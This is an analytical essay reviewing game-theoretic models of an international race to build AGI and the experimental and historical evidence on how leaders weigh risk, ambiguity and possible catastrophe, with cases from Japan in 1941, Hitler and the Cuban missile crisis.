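Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study an earlier choice, before either country has started to hurry. Both decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect safety. The country that develops AGI first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$. A country at the baseline pace has a chance $x$, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates.

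The table shows one country's expected payoffs if $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 25 percent.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 40 − $c$ |
| Accelerate | 80 − $c$ | 60 − $c$ |

If the rival accelerates, $c$ appears in both payoffs and cancels out, as in Tan's model, so accelerating is better by 20. If the rival keeps to the baseline, only a country that accelerates brings about the loss, so accelerating is better only if $c$ is below 20. The general condition for accelerating to be the better choice whatever the rival does is

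$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to race even though both would prefer that neither did. If $c$ is larger, the game is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

Which of the two happens depends on trust. Suppose a country thinks there is a probability $q$ that its rival will keep to the baseline. With the payoffs in the table, it does the same if

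$$qc > 20$$

If $c$ is 30, a side has to be at least 67 percent confident that its rival will hold back. If $c$ is 200, 10 percent is enough. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier, as long as each side gives the other some chance of holding back. Tan's result is the case where $q$ is zero, so no catastrophe is large enough. Tan finds that fear of catastrophe cannot stop a race, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can, because they make different assumptions about the rival, not because they assume different attitudes to risk.

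In a second version of their model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from their existing AI in the meantime. These earnings can sustain restraint even when the final contest looks like a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ is 10, a country gains 10 in the final contest by accelerating alone. When each round has a 10 percent chance of bringing AGI, restraint is stable if keeping to the baseline pace earns about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. When the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 10 more, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Slower development probably doesn't earn more in the meantime, however, since companies that release better models sooner presumably attract more customers.

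*The Manhattan Trap* makes the stronger claim that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes sense only if superintelligence brings a sudden and decisive military advantage. But such a sudden advance would also give rivals a reason to attack before it happened, leave little time to develop ways of controlling the superintelligence, and give enormous power to whoever ran the project at home. A country would have to avoid all of these dangers to benefit from winning.

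They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each country if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country holds back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back too, which supports their view that verification need not be perfect.

The payoff of 2 for racing alone matters most. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. It is also the most doubtful of the four numbers, because a country without a competitor would have more time for safety work, although it might still face an attack or a concentration of power at home. The argument works well against those who expect both a sudden leap and a close race, but is weaker against a government that expects to win slowly and by a wide margin.

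### When care changes the chance of catastrophe

In Tan's basic model, the system is equally safe whoever deploys it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let each country choose how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down, and in their basic model only the winner's choice affects the risk of disaster. A country gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-\eta$ if its rival wins safely, where $\eta$ measures enmity. When enmity is at its highest ($\eta = 1$), a safe victory by the rival is as bad for the country as a disaster.

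If the country with even a slightly better system is certain to win, and both know how capable the other is, a leader with an advantage of $\Delta$ chooses

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{\eta}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $s$ is the chance that it avoids a disaster. With an advantage of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it accepts a 40 percent risk of disaster. With enmity of 0.9, it accepts 67 percent. The leader is risk-neutral in both cases and takes more risk only because losing to the rival would be worse.

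Countries that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of each side's capabilities usually makes a race safer than secrecy does, but more dangerous when small leads are decisive and the rivals are very hostile to each other. Inspections that reveal progress without limiting it could therefore make a close AI race more dangerous, which is consistent with Tan's worry about a final sprint.

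Their historical evidence is less convincing. They suggest that the United States built missiles in a hurry after 1958 because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. But they also report that by 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Most of the more than 1,000 American missiles in place by 1965 came after that discovery, so the mistaken belief cannot explain the whole build-up.

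*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a similar contest to argue that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest. A state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. Winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth $-C$, where $C$ can be greater than 1. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states.

| | $C$ above which a joint pause is stable | $C$ above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
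|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, luck matters little | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 0.3, luck matters little | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |

As the last column shows, the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can lead a state to pause even when its rival races. This is compatible with the cancellation effect because a state that pauses can still win. In the first row, it has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its system would then be safe. Pausing therefore reduces the total risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. It also reduces the state's chance of winning safely from 42.5 to 18 percent, so pausing is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be very bad.

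The model uses "pause" in an odd sense. Even if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. A real moratorium would stop both states from building it, and neither could be sure that building it would ever become safe. The model is better evidence that states can gain by slowing down for safety work than that they can gain by stopping.

Uneven capabilities can also lead the weaker state to race. Suppose that the loser gets nothing, luck matters little, and one state has a 90 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The stronger state pauses, whatever its rival does, once $C$ reaches about 1. The weaker state keeps racing against a paused leader until $C$ reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Between these values, the leader pauses while the weaker state races, even though both are risk-neutral and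 agree about the danger.

### Is defeat as bad as catastrophe?

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. They assume that a state concerned above all with its own survival considers domination by a rival as bad as human extinction. Building superintelligence is therefore half as likely to lead to the worst outcome as holding back, so the United States builds it.

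The answer can change if extinction is worse than domination. Suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Holding back then means a 2 percent chance of extinction and an 18 percent chance of domination. If the United States cares only about avoiding these two outcomes, it should build superintelligence only if domination is more than 44 percent as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton put domination well below that threshold. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

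Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware that would let AI chips prove how someone had used them or block forbidden uses, ask when states would keep an agreement based on such chips. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state. A state that breaks it starts a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability $r$. Otherwise the state wins with probability $w$, and victory is worth $U$. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, so a state keeps the agreement if

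$$U(1-r)w < 1$$

If victory is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state needs at least a 74 percent chance of winning before breaking the agreement pays. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep its chances below that. Above a risk of 33 percent, breaking it never pays. (The formula they print for this second threshold would give 67 percent, but it does not follow from their own condition.)

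They admit that ranking defeat equally with catastrophe is probably unrealistic, because states would likely prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. They say this preference could make breaking the agreement more tempting. A state that finds defeat more tolerable has less to fear from starting a race it might lose. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, for example, a 61 percent chance of winning is enough.

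But a state can also prefer defeat to catastrophe because it considers catastrophe especially bad. If defeat stays at 0 and catastrophe is worth −1, the state needs an 81 percent chance of winning. If catastrophe is worth −5, even certain victory is not enough. To predict whether a government will keep an agreement, we therefore need to know how both outcomes compare with the peace it already has, not only that it would rather lose to a rival than to an AI.

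The ranking matters less in a race like Tan's, where the rival will deploy anyway and its system is as safe as the state's own. The state can then change only whether it wins or loses if the world survives, however terrible extinction may be.

### How much extinction risk would a country accept without a rival?

Removing the rival makes it easier to see the effect of attitudes to risk. Suppose that a country can use AI to multiply everyone's income permanently by $G$, but doing so brings a one-time risk $r$ of extinction. People value each year of life at

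$$u = b + \frac{G^{1-\theta} - 1}{1-\theta}$$

where death is worth 0 and $b$ is the value of a year at today's income. The second term becomes the logarithm of $G$ when $\theta$ is 1. A person with a $\theta$ of 0 is risk-neutral about income, and a higher $\theta$ means more aversion to risk. The country accepts AI if $(1-r)u$ is greater than $b$.

The table gives the highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth five times a year's income. The multiple of five is only an illustration, and a higher multiple would lower every entry except those in the last column that approach 100 percent.

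| $\theta$ | Income rises tenfold | Income rises a thousandfold | Income rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 92% | Approaches 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 58% | Approaches 100% |
| 2 | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 9% |

People with a $\theta$ of 1 are risk-averse, since they would refuse an even chance of doubling or halving their income if it came with any fee. Yet they would accept a 58 percent chance of extinction in return for a thousandfold increase in income. So taking an enormous gamble on AI does not show that someone likes risk, even when they have no rival.

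When $\theta$ is above 1, the size of the gain hardly affects how much risk is worth taking because, as the economist Charles Jones wrote in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same pattern in a fuller model, where the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption towards a ceiling. In that model, a planner acting for society tolerates very little risk when $\theta$ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow. When $\theta$ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends more on growth.

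Longer lives raise the risk people would accept, because extra years do not lose value the way extra income does. If AI doubled people's remaining years without changing their incomes, they would accept a risk of up to 50 percent at any value of $\theta$. If it also raised incomes without limit, people with a $\theta$ of 3 would accept 55 percent, compared with 9 percent for the higher incomes alone.

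This calculation values later years as much as earlier ones and counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, and a government that gave them much weight would accept far less risk, even to greatly extend the lives of people alive now. A government whose leaders hope to live longer themselves might accept more risk than its citizens' descendants would want.

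Fear of extinction may not make people more careful. Growiec and Prettner, whose work Tan discusses, find that people invest less in preventing extinction when the risk of it is higher, because they are less likely to see the future and so become more impatient.

Competition can override even strong caution. People with a $\theta$ of 3 would refuse a 10 percent risk of extinction for any increase in income, but if their government expected a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system, it could still prefer to deploy first. If the government had a lead it could keep while delaying, but hurried anyway, fear of the rival would no longer be a good explanation. It might like risk, but it might also be risk-averse and expect very large gains, or not believe the warnings.

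## What is known about decision-makers' attitudes to risk and ambiguity

Experiments can separate a liking for risk from other reasons for taking a gamble, because the experimenter sets the odds and payoffs and tells participants both. Most experiments use students and small sums of money. A few have used politicians and diplomats, but for decisions about war and peace we have to rely mainly on historical records.

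### A laboratory test of the losing side's gamble

Miettinen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Fearon's model. They had 316 undergraduates at the University of Jena negotiate in pairs over 200 units of money, worth 14 euros. If a pair failed to agree, the stronger player kept all 200 units and the weaker one got 10. The weaker player could accept this or escalate, which cost both players the same amount and led to a random draw. If the weaker player won the draw, they took 80 units from the stronger player but still had less. Both players knew the odds and the costs.

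In half of the groups, escalation gave each player the average result of the draw for certain. Comparing these groups with the others shows how much the risk itself mattered.

| Cost of escalation to each player, and weaker player's chance of winning | Average gain from escalating instead of giving in | Failed to agree (random draw) | Chose to escalate (random draw) | Chose to escalate (certain outcome) |
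|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, 70% | +46 | 51% | 89% | 83% |
| 58 units, 70% | −2 | 38% | 73% | 48% |
| 10 units, 10% | −2 | 47% | 64% | 48% |

In the last two rows, escalating lost the weaker player 2 units on average, yet most players escalated when the outcome was random. A taste for gambling explains only part of this, because nearly half escalated even when the outcome was certain, taking 8 units when they could have had 10. When escalation cost 58 units, this choice also cut the stronger player's payoff from 200 to 86. Many players were apparently willing to give up 2 units to reduce the stronger player's lead.

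The random draw raised the escalation rate by a further 25 percentage points when escalation was expensive and by 16 points when the odds were poor. Only the first effect remained among experienced players. Risk-averse players would have escalated less when the outcome was random.

Miettinen and colleagues explain this by treating the gap between the players as a loss in prospect theory's sense, so that each additional unit of the gap hurts a little less than the one before. Suppose the pain is the square root of the gap. In the expensive case, a certain gap of 78 units hurts by 8.8. The draw gives a 70 percent chance of a gap of 30 and a 30 percent chance of a gap of 190, which also averages 78 but hurts by only 8.0 on average. This explanation works only if the reference point is the other player's payoff. A player whose reference point was zero, with the loss aversion that Tversky and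 Kahneman estimated, would have refused a draw that could leave him with a loss of 48 units.

Higher costs made conflict less likely. Fewer weaker players escalated, and more pairs reached an agreement, mainly because the stronger players became less aggressive. Multiplying the rates for the random draw suggests that about 45 percent of negotiations would end in escalation at the low cost and 28 percent at the high cost. Making the outcome riskier did not noticeably change how often pairs agreed.

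The first row also directly tests the claim that rivals with the same information will settle. Two selfish, risk-neutral players would accept at least 56 and 134 units, which leaves a bargaining range of 10 units, but half of the pairs failed to agree. An equal split was often the most common offer, and it lies outside that range because the stronger player expects more than 100 units from a conflict. So ideas of fairness can prevent a settlement even when selfish, risk-neutral players would have room to agree. But insisting on fairness cost players little, since giving up 2 units cost them only 14 cents.

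### Other experiments in which both sides know the odds

In the coin-toss experiments by Kimbrough and colleagues, people likewise fought when they could have done better by settling, though many who lost a toss accepted the result. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), whose work Miettinen and colleagues discuss, found that bargainers respond less to differences in strength than selfish players would. A strong player whose rival demands nearly half is in a similar position to Strongland, which would reject a fair-looking division that ignored its strength.

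In *Balance of Power and the Propensity of Conflict* (2017), Herbst, Konrad and Morath found that unequal strength made conflict more likely when the players chose their own demands, but not when they responded to a mediator's proposal. The calculations with $\rho$ imply that unequal strength makes conflict less likely between rivals who like risk, because their bargaining range is hardest to preserve at even odds. In the laboratory, uncertainty about what the other player will demand seems to matter more than the shape of the players' utility curves.

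McBride and Skaperdas, in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2014), studied fights that gave the winner a lasting advantage. People fought more often when the future mattered more. These fights resemble a contest for a decisive strategic advantage. Players don't have to like risk to choose them, because a player who wins once can stop paying for later fights.

### Do politicians choose differently?

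Students may be a poor guide to how the people who run governments make decisions. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with people outside politics on a set of decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors. How a choice was described strongly affected how much risk they took. They were also more inclined than others to continue a failing course of action they had invested in, and to keep whatever policy the researchers presented as the status quo.

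Linde and Vis reached a slightly more favourable conclusion in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (2017), an experiment with members of the Dutch parliament. The members departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. The sample was small because the parliament has only 225 members. In hypothetical political choices, the members' reference points seemed to depend more on votes than on policy. A leader who judges outcomes this way might see a treaty as a loss because he would lose votes, even if he thought it was good for the country.

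People with experience of diplomacy also seem to bargain harder. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), LeVeck and colleagues studied how 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years' experience, played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did, and the more experienced leaders demanded more. If they behave like this in real negotiations, a settlement that gives a weaker country only slightly more than it expects from war may fail, as it did in Jena.

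These studies do not suggest that officials make decisions differently from other people. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. However, the average politician may not resemble the one who becomes president, and none of these studies measured the attitudes of a head of government during a crisis.

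### Officials who dislike unknown odds

The best evidence on attitudes to ambiguity comes from climate policy. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference and found that most avoided ambiguity. *Berger and Bosetti (2020) on Ambiguity Attitudes of Policymakers* (2022), a summary of the published article, reports a sample of 80 policymakers, and another 189 university students in a laboratory experiment.

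Researchers can test whether people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn because they cannot do the arithmetic by offering them a compound risk, such as a ball drawn from an urn that was itself picked at random from several with known contents. A person who handles compound risks correctly but still avoids unknown odds is not just confused by having two steps. In Berger and Bosetti's *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most participants, students and policymakers alike, combined simple compound probabilities correctly but treated unknown probabilities differently. Among the policymakers in Paris, country of origin and skill with numbers affected attitudes to compound risk but not attitudes to ambiguity.

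This makes it less likely that better-trained advisers would remove ambiguity aversion. As in the earlier calculations, the aversion favours the option with the better-known odds, whether that is war or settlement.

Berger and Bosetti also found that aversion to ambiguity stayed constant relative to a person's wealth. If wealth and stakes both grew a hundredfold, people with this attitude would give up the same fraction of the stake to avoid unknown odds. This gives some reason to think the attitude might hold at larger stakes, but the experiment covered only a tiny part of the range between a cash prize and national power.

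In another study from the Paris conference, *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti and Liu (2017) report that policymakers gave scientific forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. European business students started from similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts. Showing the policymakers each model's estimate as well as the overall range made them respond more to the forecasts.

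Two governments could therefore receive the same report on an AI system and still disagree about the danger. Their slowness to change their views also has an advantage, because a single alarming report would be less likely to persuade them that a breakout was imminent. We do not know whether defence officials share these habits, and people who choose a career in climate policy may be unusually worried about uncertain disasters.

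### How well prospect theory has held up

Prospect theory has held up well when other researchers repeated its experiments, unlike many famous results in psychology. Ruggeri and colleagues, in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (2020), put the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched for 94 percent of the questions, though some effects were weaker than in the original. Twelve of the 13 comparisons on which the theory rests also held. Like the original, the study used hypothetical choices, so it shows that the pattern is common but not that it holds when people have a lot to lose.

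A more recent dispute is about why people choose this way. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea compared how people value lotteries and riskless payments he called mirrors. A lottery pays the contents of one box chosen at random from 100, while a mirror pays the average of all 100. If 10 boxes each contain 25 dollars and the rest are empty, the mirror always pays 2.50 dollars. People overvalued and undervalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, even though a mirror has no probabilities to distort. Those who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to show the strongest prospect-theory patterns with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind the theory comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated options rather than from true attitudes to risk.

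Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues replied in 2025 that many participants had not understood how mirrors paid out. Among those who answered every comprehension question correctly, the errors with mirrors largely disappeared, while the patterns with lotteries remained. The objection is serious but not decisive, because excluding confused participants removes the people for whom complexity matters most.

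For a settlement between governments, the dispute matters more for correcting leaders' errors than for predicting them. Leaders would probably make the same errors whichever side is right, because a war is harder to value than any lottery. If Oprea is right, a simpler comparison of the options might correct those errors. Clearer explanations could plausibly reduce probability weighting. When two rivals each counted the whole prize as theirs, that weighting roughly doubled the cost of fighting at which they would still refuse to settle. But a leader who really does feel that getting half the prize is a painful loss would still feel that way after a good briefing.

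### Simulated crises over AI

Researchers can't experiment with real wars, so some ask officials and experts to act one out. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which players compete to develop artificial general intelligence and may attack the rival's AI programme with cyberattacks or military force. The game is partly meant to show how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect tolerance for risk. RAND had only begun to play it by April 2026 and describes the results as initial observations and hypotheses. It has not reported a measured level of risk tolerance, and the game is better regarded as a research method than as evidence of what either government would do.

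An earlier RAND exercise suggests that willingness to gamble depends on beliefs about the prize. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, how seriously participants took options that could destabilise a crisis depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of reaching AGI first would be. Two players with the same attitude to risk could therefore disagree about an attack because only one of them expected the winner to dominate.

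Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a much larger game, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, in which 580 players faced a simulated crisis involving nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Uncertainty about whether their own nuclear command systems were vulnerable did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who were too confident that they could disable the enemy's systems. This fits the finding that officials tend to avoid ambiguity, and it suggests that a government convinced it has a winning cyberweapon could be more dangerous than one that does not know the odds.

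Instructions can make players appear to like risk. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They avoided war in two versions. In a third, the designers told one country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes. The designers played each version only a few times, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if it wasn't, the third version doesn't show that the players liked gambling, because the instruction had made a compromise worth less to one of them.

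Games with human players also have this problem. War on the Rocks notes that they give players a strong bias towards action that real governments don't fully share. Players who have set aside a day for a simulated crisis may find it dull to settle in the first hour.

### Reading a state's attitude from its alliances

Bueno de Mesquita tried to measure states' attitudes to risk from the alliances they chose. He reasoned that alliances make a state safer but limit its freedom to set its own policies. His measure treats a state as risk-acceptant if its alliances leave it more exposed than necessary, because it has accepted danger in return for that freedom.

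The measure compares a state's actual vulnerability with the lowest and highest it could have had under other alliances. In simplified form,

$$R = \frac{2V - V_{min} - V_{max}}{V_{max} - V_{min}}$$

where $V$ is its vulnerability. If this could have been anything from 10 to 90 and is actually 70, $R$ is 0.5 on a scale from −1, the most cautious, to 1, the most risk-acceptant. Researchers could calculate such scores for many states and years, which made the measure attractive for statistical studies of war.

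But the scores are hard to interpret. A country may stay out of alliances because it values independence, not because it prefers a gamble to its average outcome. Or it may have wanted allies and found none. O'Neill's objection also applies, because the score depends on a scale of vulnerability that the analyst constructed.

Alliances also change too slowly for us to learn much from them about individual leaders. The United States has belonged to NATO since 1949, under presidents as different as Carter and Trump. China's only formal defence treaty, with North Korea, dates from 1961. A score based on these treaties would be weak evidence of how Trump or Xi would choose between a limit on AI and a race.

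Researchers have also studied leaders' backgrounds. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), Horowitz and Stam found that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start conflicts, as were former rebels. These findings help predict behaviour, but they don't isolate attitudes to risk. Former soldiers might start conflicts because they overestimate what force can achieve, and former rebels might have won power because they were good at fighting.

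### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States looks like a clear example of a gamble. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which cut off most of Japan's oil supply. The American terms for lifting the embargo included withdrawal from China. Japanese leaders knew that the American economy was many times larger than theirs, and hoped that early victories would lead to a negotiated peace.

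Suppose that accepting the terms would have let Japan keep half of what it valued, while war gave it a 20 percent chance of keeping everything and an 80 percent chance of keeping nothing. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the same choice can be explained in very different ways.

| Explanation | What would make war more attractive than the terms | Evidence that would support it |
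|---|---|---|
| Liking for risk | A $\rho$ above about 2.3 | Similar gambles when Japan was secure and had good alternatives |
| Loss frame | A stronger taste for avoiding losses than in the 1992 estimates, which imply a 36% chance is needed | Leaders compare the terms with what Japan already held, and would have refused the same odds to gain it |
| Commitment problem | An expectation of eventually keeping less than two fifths of the half on offer | A reliable guarantee against later demands would have changed the decision |
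| Optimism | A belief that the chance of victory was above 50% | Confident private estimates of the odds |

A general liking for risk is a poor explanation for Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941. That summer, Japan's leaders considered attacking the Soviet Union while German armies were advancing on Moscow, and decided to wait. Optimism doesn't explain the decision well either, because in August a government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. Hideki Tojo, then the war minister, reportedly answered that wars do not go according to plan and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904. He was giving weight to the best case because nobody could be sure of the odds, more than claiming that the odds were good.

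The records support both remaining explanations. In October Tojo told the cabinet that withdrawing troops would destroy what Japan had gained from its war in China, which is how someone in a loss frame would talk. He added that withdrawal would endanger Japan's control of Manchuria and Korea, which is a worry about commitment, because each concession would make the next harder to refuse.

The timing of Japan's attack supports the commitment-problem explanation. Japan was using up its oil reserves, and its naval planners expected the fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944. But under Powell's condition, declining relative strength isn't enough by itself to explain an attack. If Japan's chance of winning was about to fall by 20 percentage points, a risk-neutral government would attack only if it expected the war to destroy less than a sixth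 of the prize. On this explanation, the attack therefore makes sense only if Japan's leaders really believed the war would be short, or if they also had a preference for avoiding losses.

The best test of Japan's motives would have been an American offer that let Japan keep its oil supply and its fleet's relative strength in return for leaving China. A government worried mainly about its future weakness should have accepted, while one that could not bear to lose its conquests should have refused. The United States never made such an offer, so historians can only look for officials who discussed something like it in private.

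### Hitler as the possible exception

Fearon named Hitler as a possible exception to the rule that leaders dislike risk, and the evidence that Hitler sought risk is stronger than the evidence that Japan's leaders did. In late August 1939, when Hermann Göring urged him to stop going for broke, Hitler replied that he had done so all his life. He also kept gambling when he was winning, invading the Soviet Union in June 1941 when he already controlled most of Europe. A leader who takes risks only to avoid losses should have become more cautious after defeating France.

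The loss frame could still apply if Hitler already counted an empire in the east as Germany's own. That idea fits his earlier demands better, since the Treaty of Versailles had taken territory that many Germans still regarded as theirs, but his plans went well beyond the borders of 1914. If any unachieved ambition can serve as a reference point, the theory is compatible with every war of conquest.

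Hitler also talked like a leader with a commitment problem. At a meeting in November 1937 he said Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its rivals would rearm and its advantage would shrink. In August 1939 he told his generals the economy could hold out for only a few more years. Germany's own rearmament had caused much of this pressure. Hitler used the temporary lead to expand, whereas a leader who only wanted to avoid falling behind could have proposed limits on everyone's weapons.

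The Munich agreement of 1938 is the closest there is to a test of whether a risk-seeking leader would accept a settlement. Britain and France gave Hitler the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia, without a war. He accepted, which an extreme gambler might not have done, but he later complained that the settlement had spoiled his plans, and he occupied Prague within six months. Better guarantees for Germany would not have solved the problem, since it was Hitler who could not be trusted to keep the deal. The records are also consistent with overconfidence rather than a taste for risk, because he expected the Soviet Union to collapse within months of a German invasion.

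### From a few euros to the survival of a state

Larger sums usually make people more cautious. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury found that people became more risk-averse when real payments rose twentyfold or more, but not when the larger payments were hypothetical. If this pattern held at the stakes of war, risk-seeking would rarely eliminate the bargaining range.

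People can become more willing to take risks after a large disappointment. Post and colleagues, in *Deal or No Deal?* (2008), studied 151 contestants on television shows in which people could win very large sums. Contestants refused generous offers after bad luck had removed the biggest prizes. They also took more risk after unusually good luck, which prospect theory can explain if they were slow to count their new winnings as their own. So reference points matter for large sums too, though the contestants were gambling with money the producers had given them and could not lose their own.

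The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to governments than their size. If fighting would do great damage, only a strong taste for gambling would rule out a settlement, and the experiments give little reason to expect one. But if fighting would do little damage, a slight bias toward gambling is enough, and the experiments are far too imprecise to show that two particular leaders don't have it. The group experiments by Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues also suggest that a cabinet would not reliably correct this bias.

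Choices that risk extinction or national destruction are even harder to study, because researchers cannot repeat them or pay participants according to the outcome. The nearest real cases are nuclear crises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even, and he still ordered a naval blockade. But he chose the blockade over the air strike that several advisers wanted, and he ended the crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. He was willing to make that concession as long as the public did not see it as a loss.
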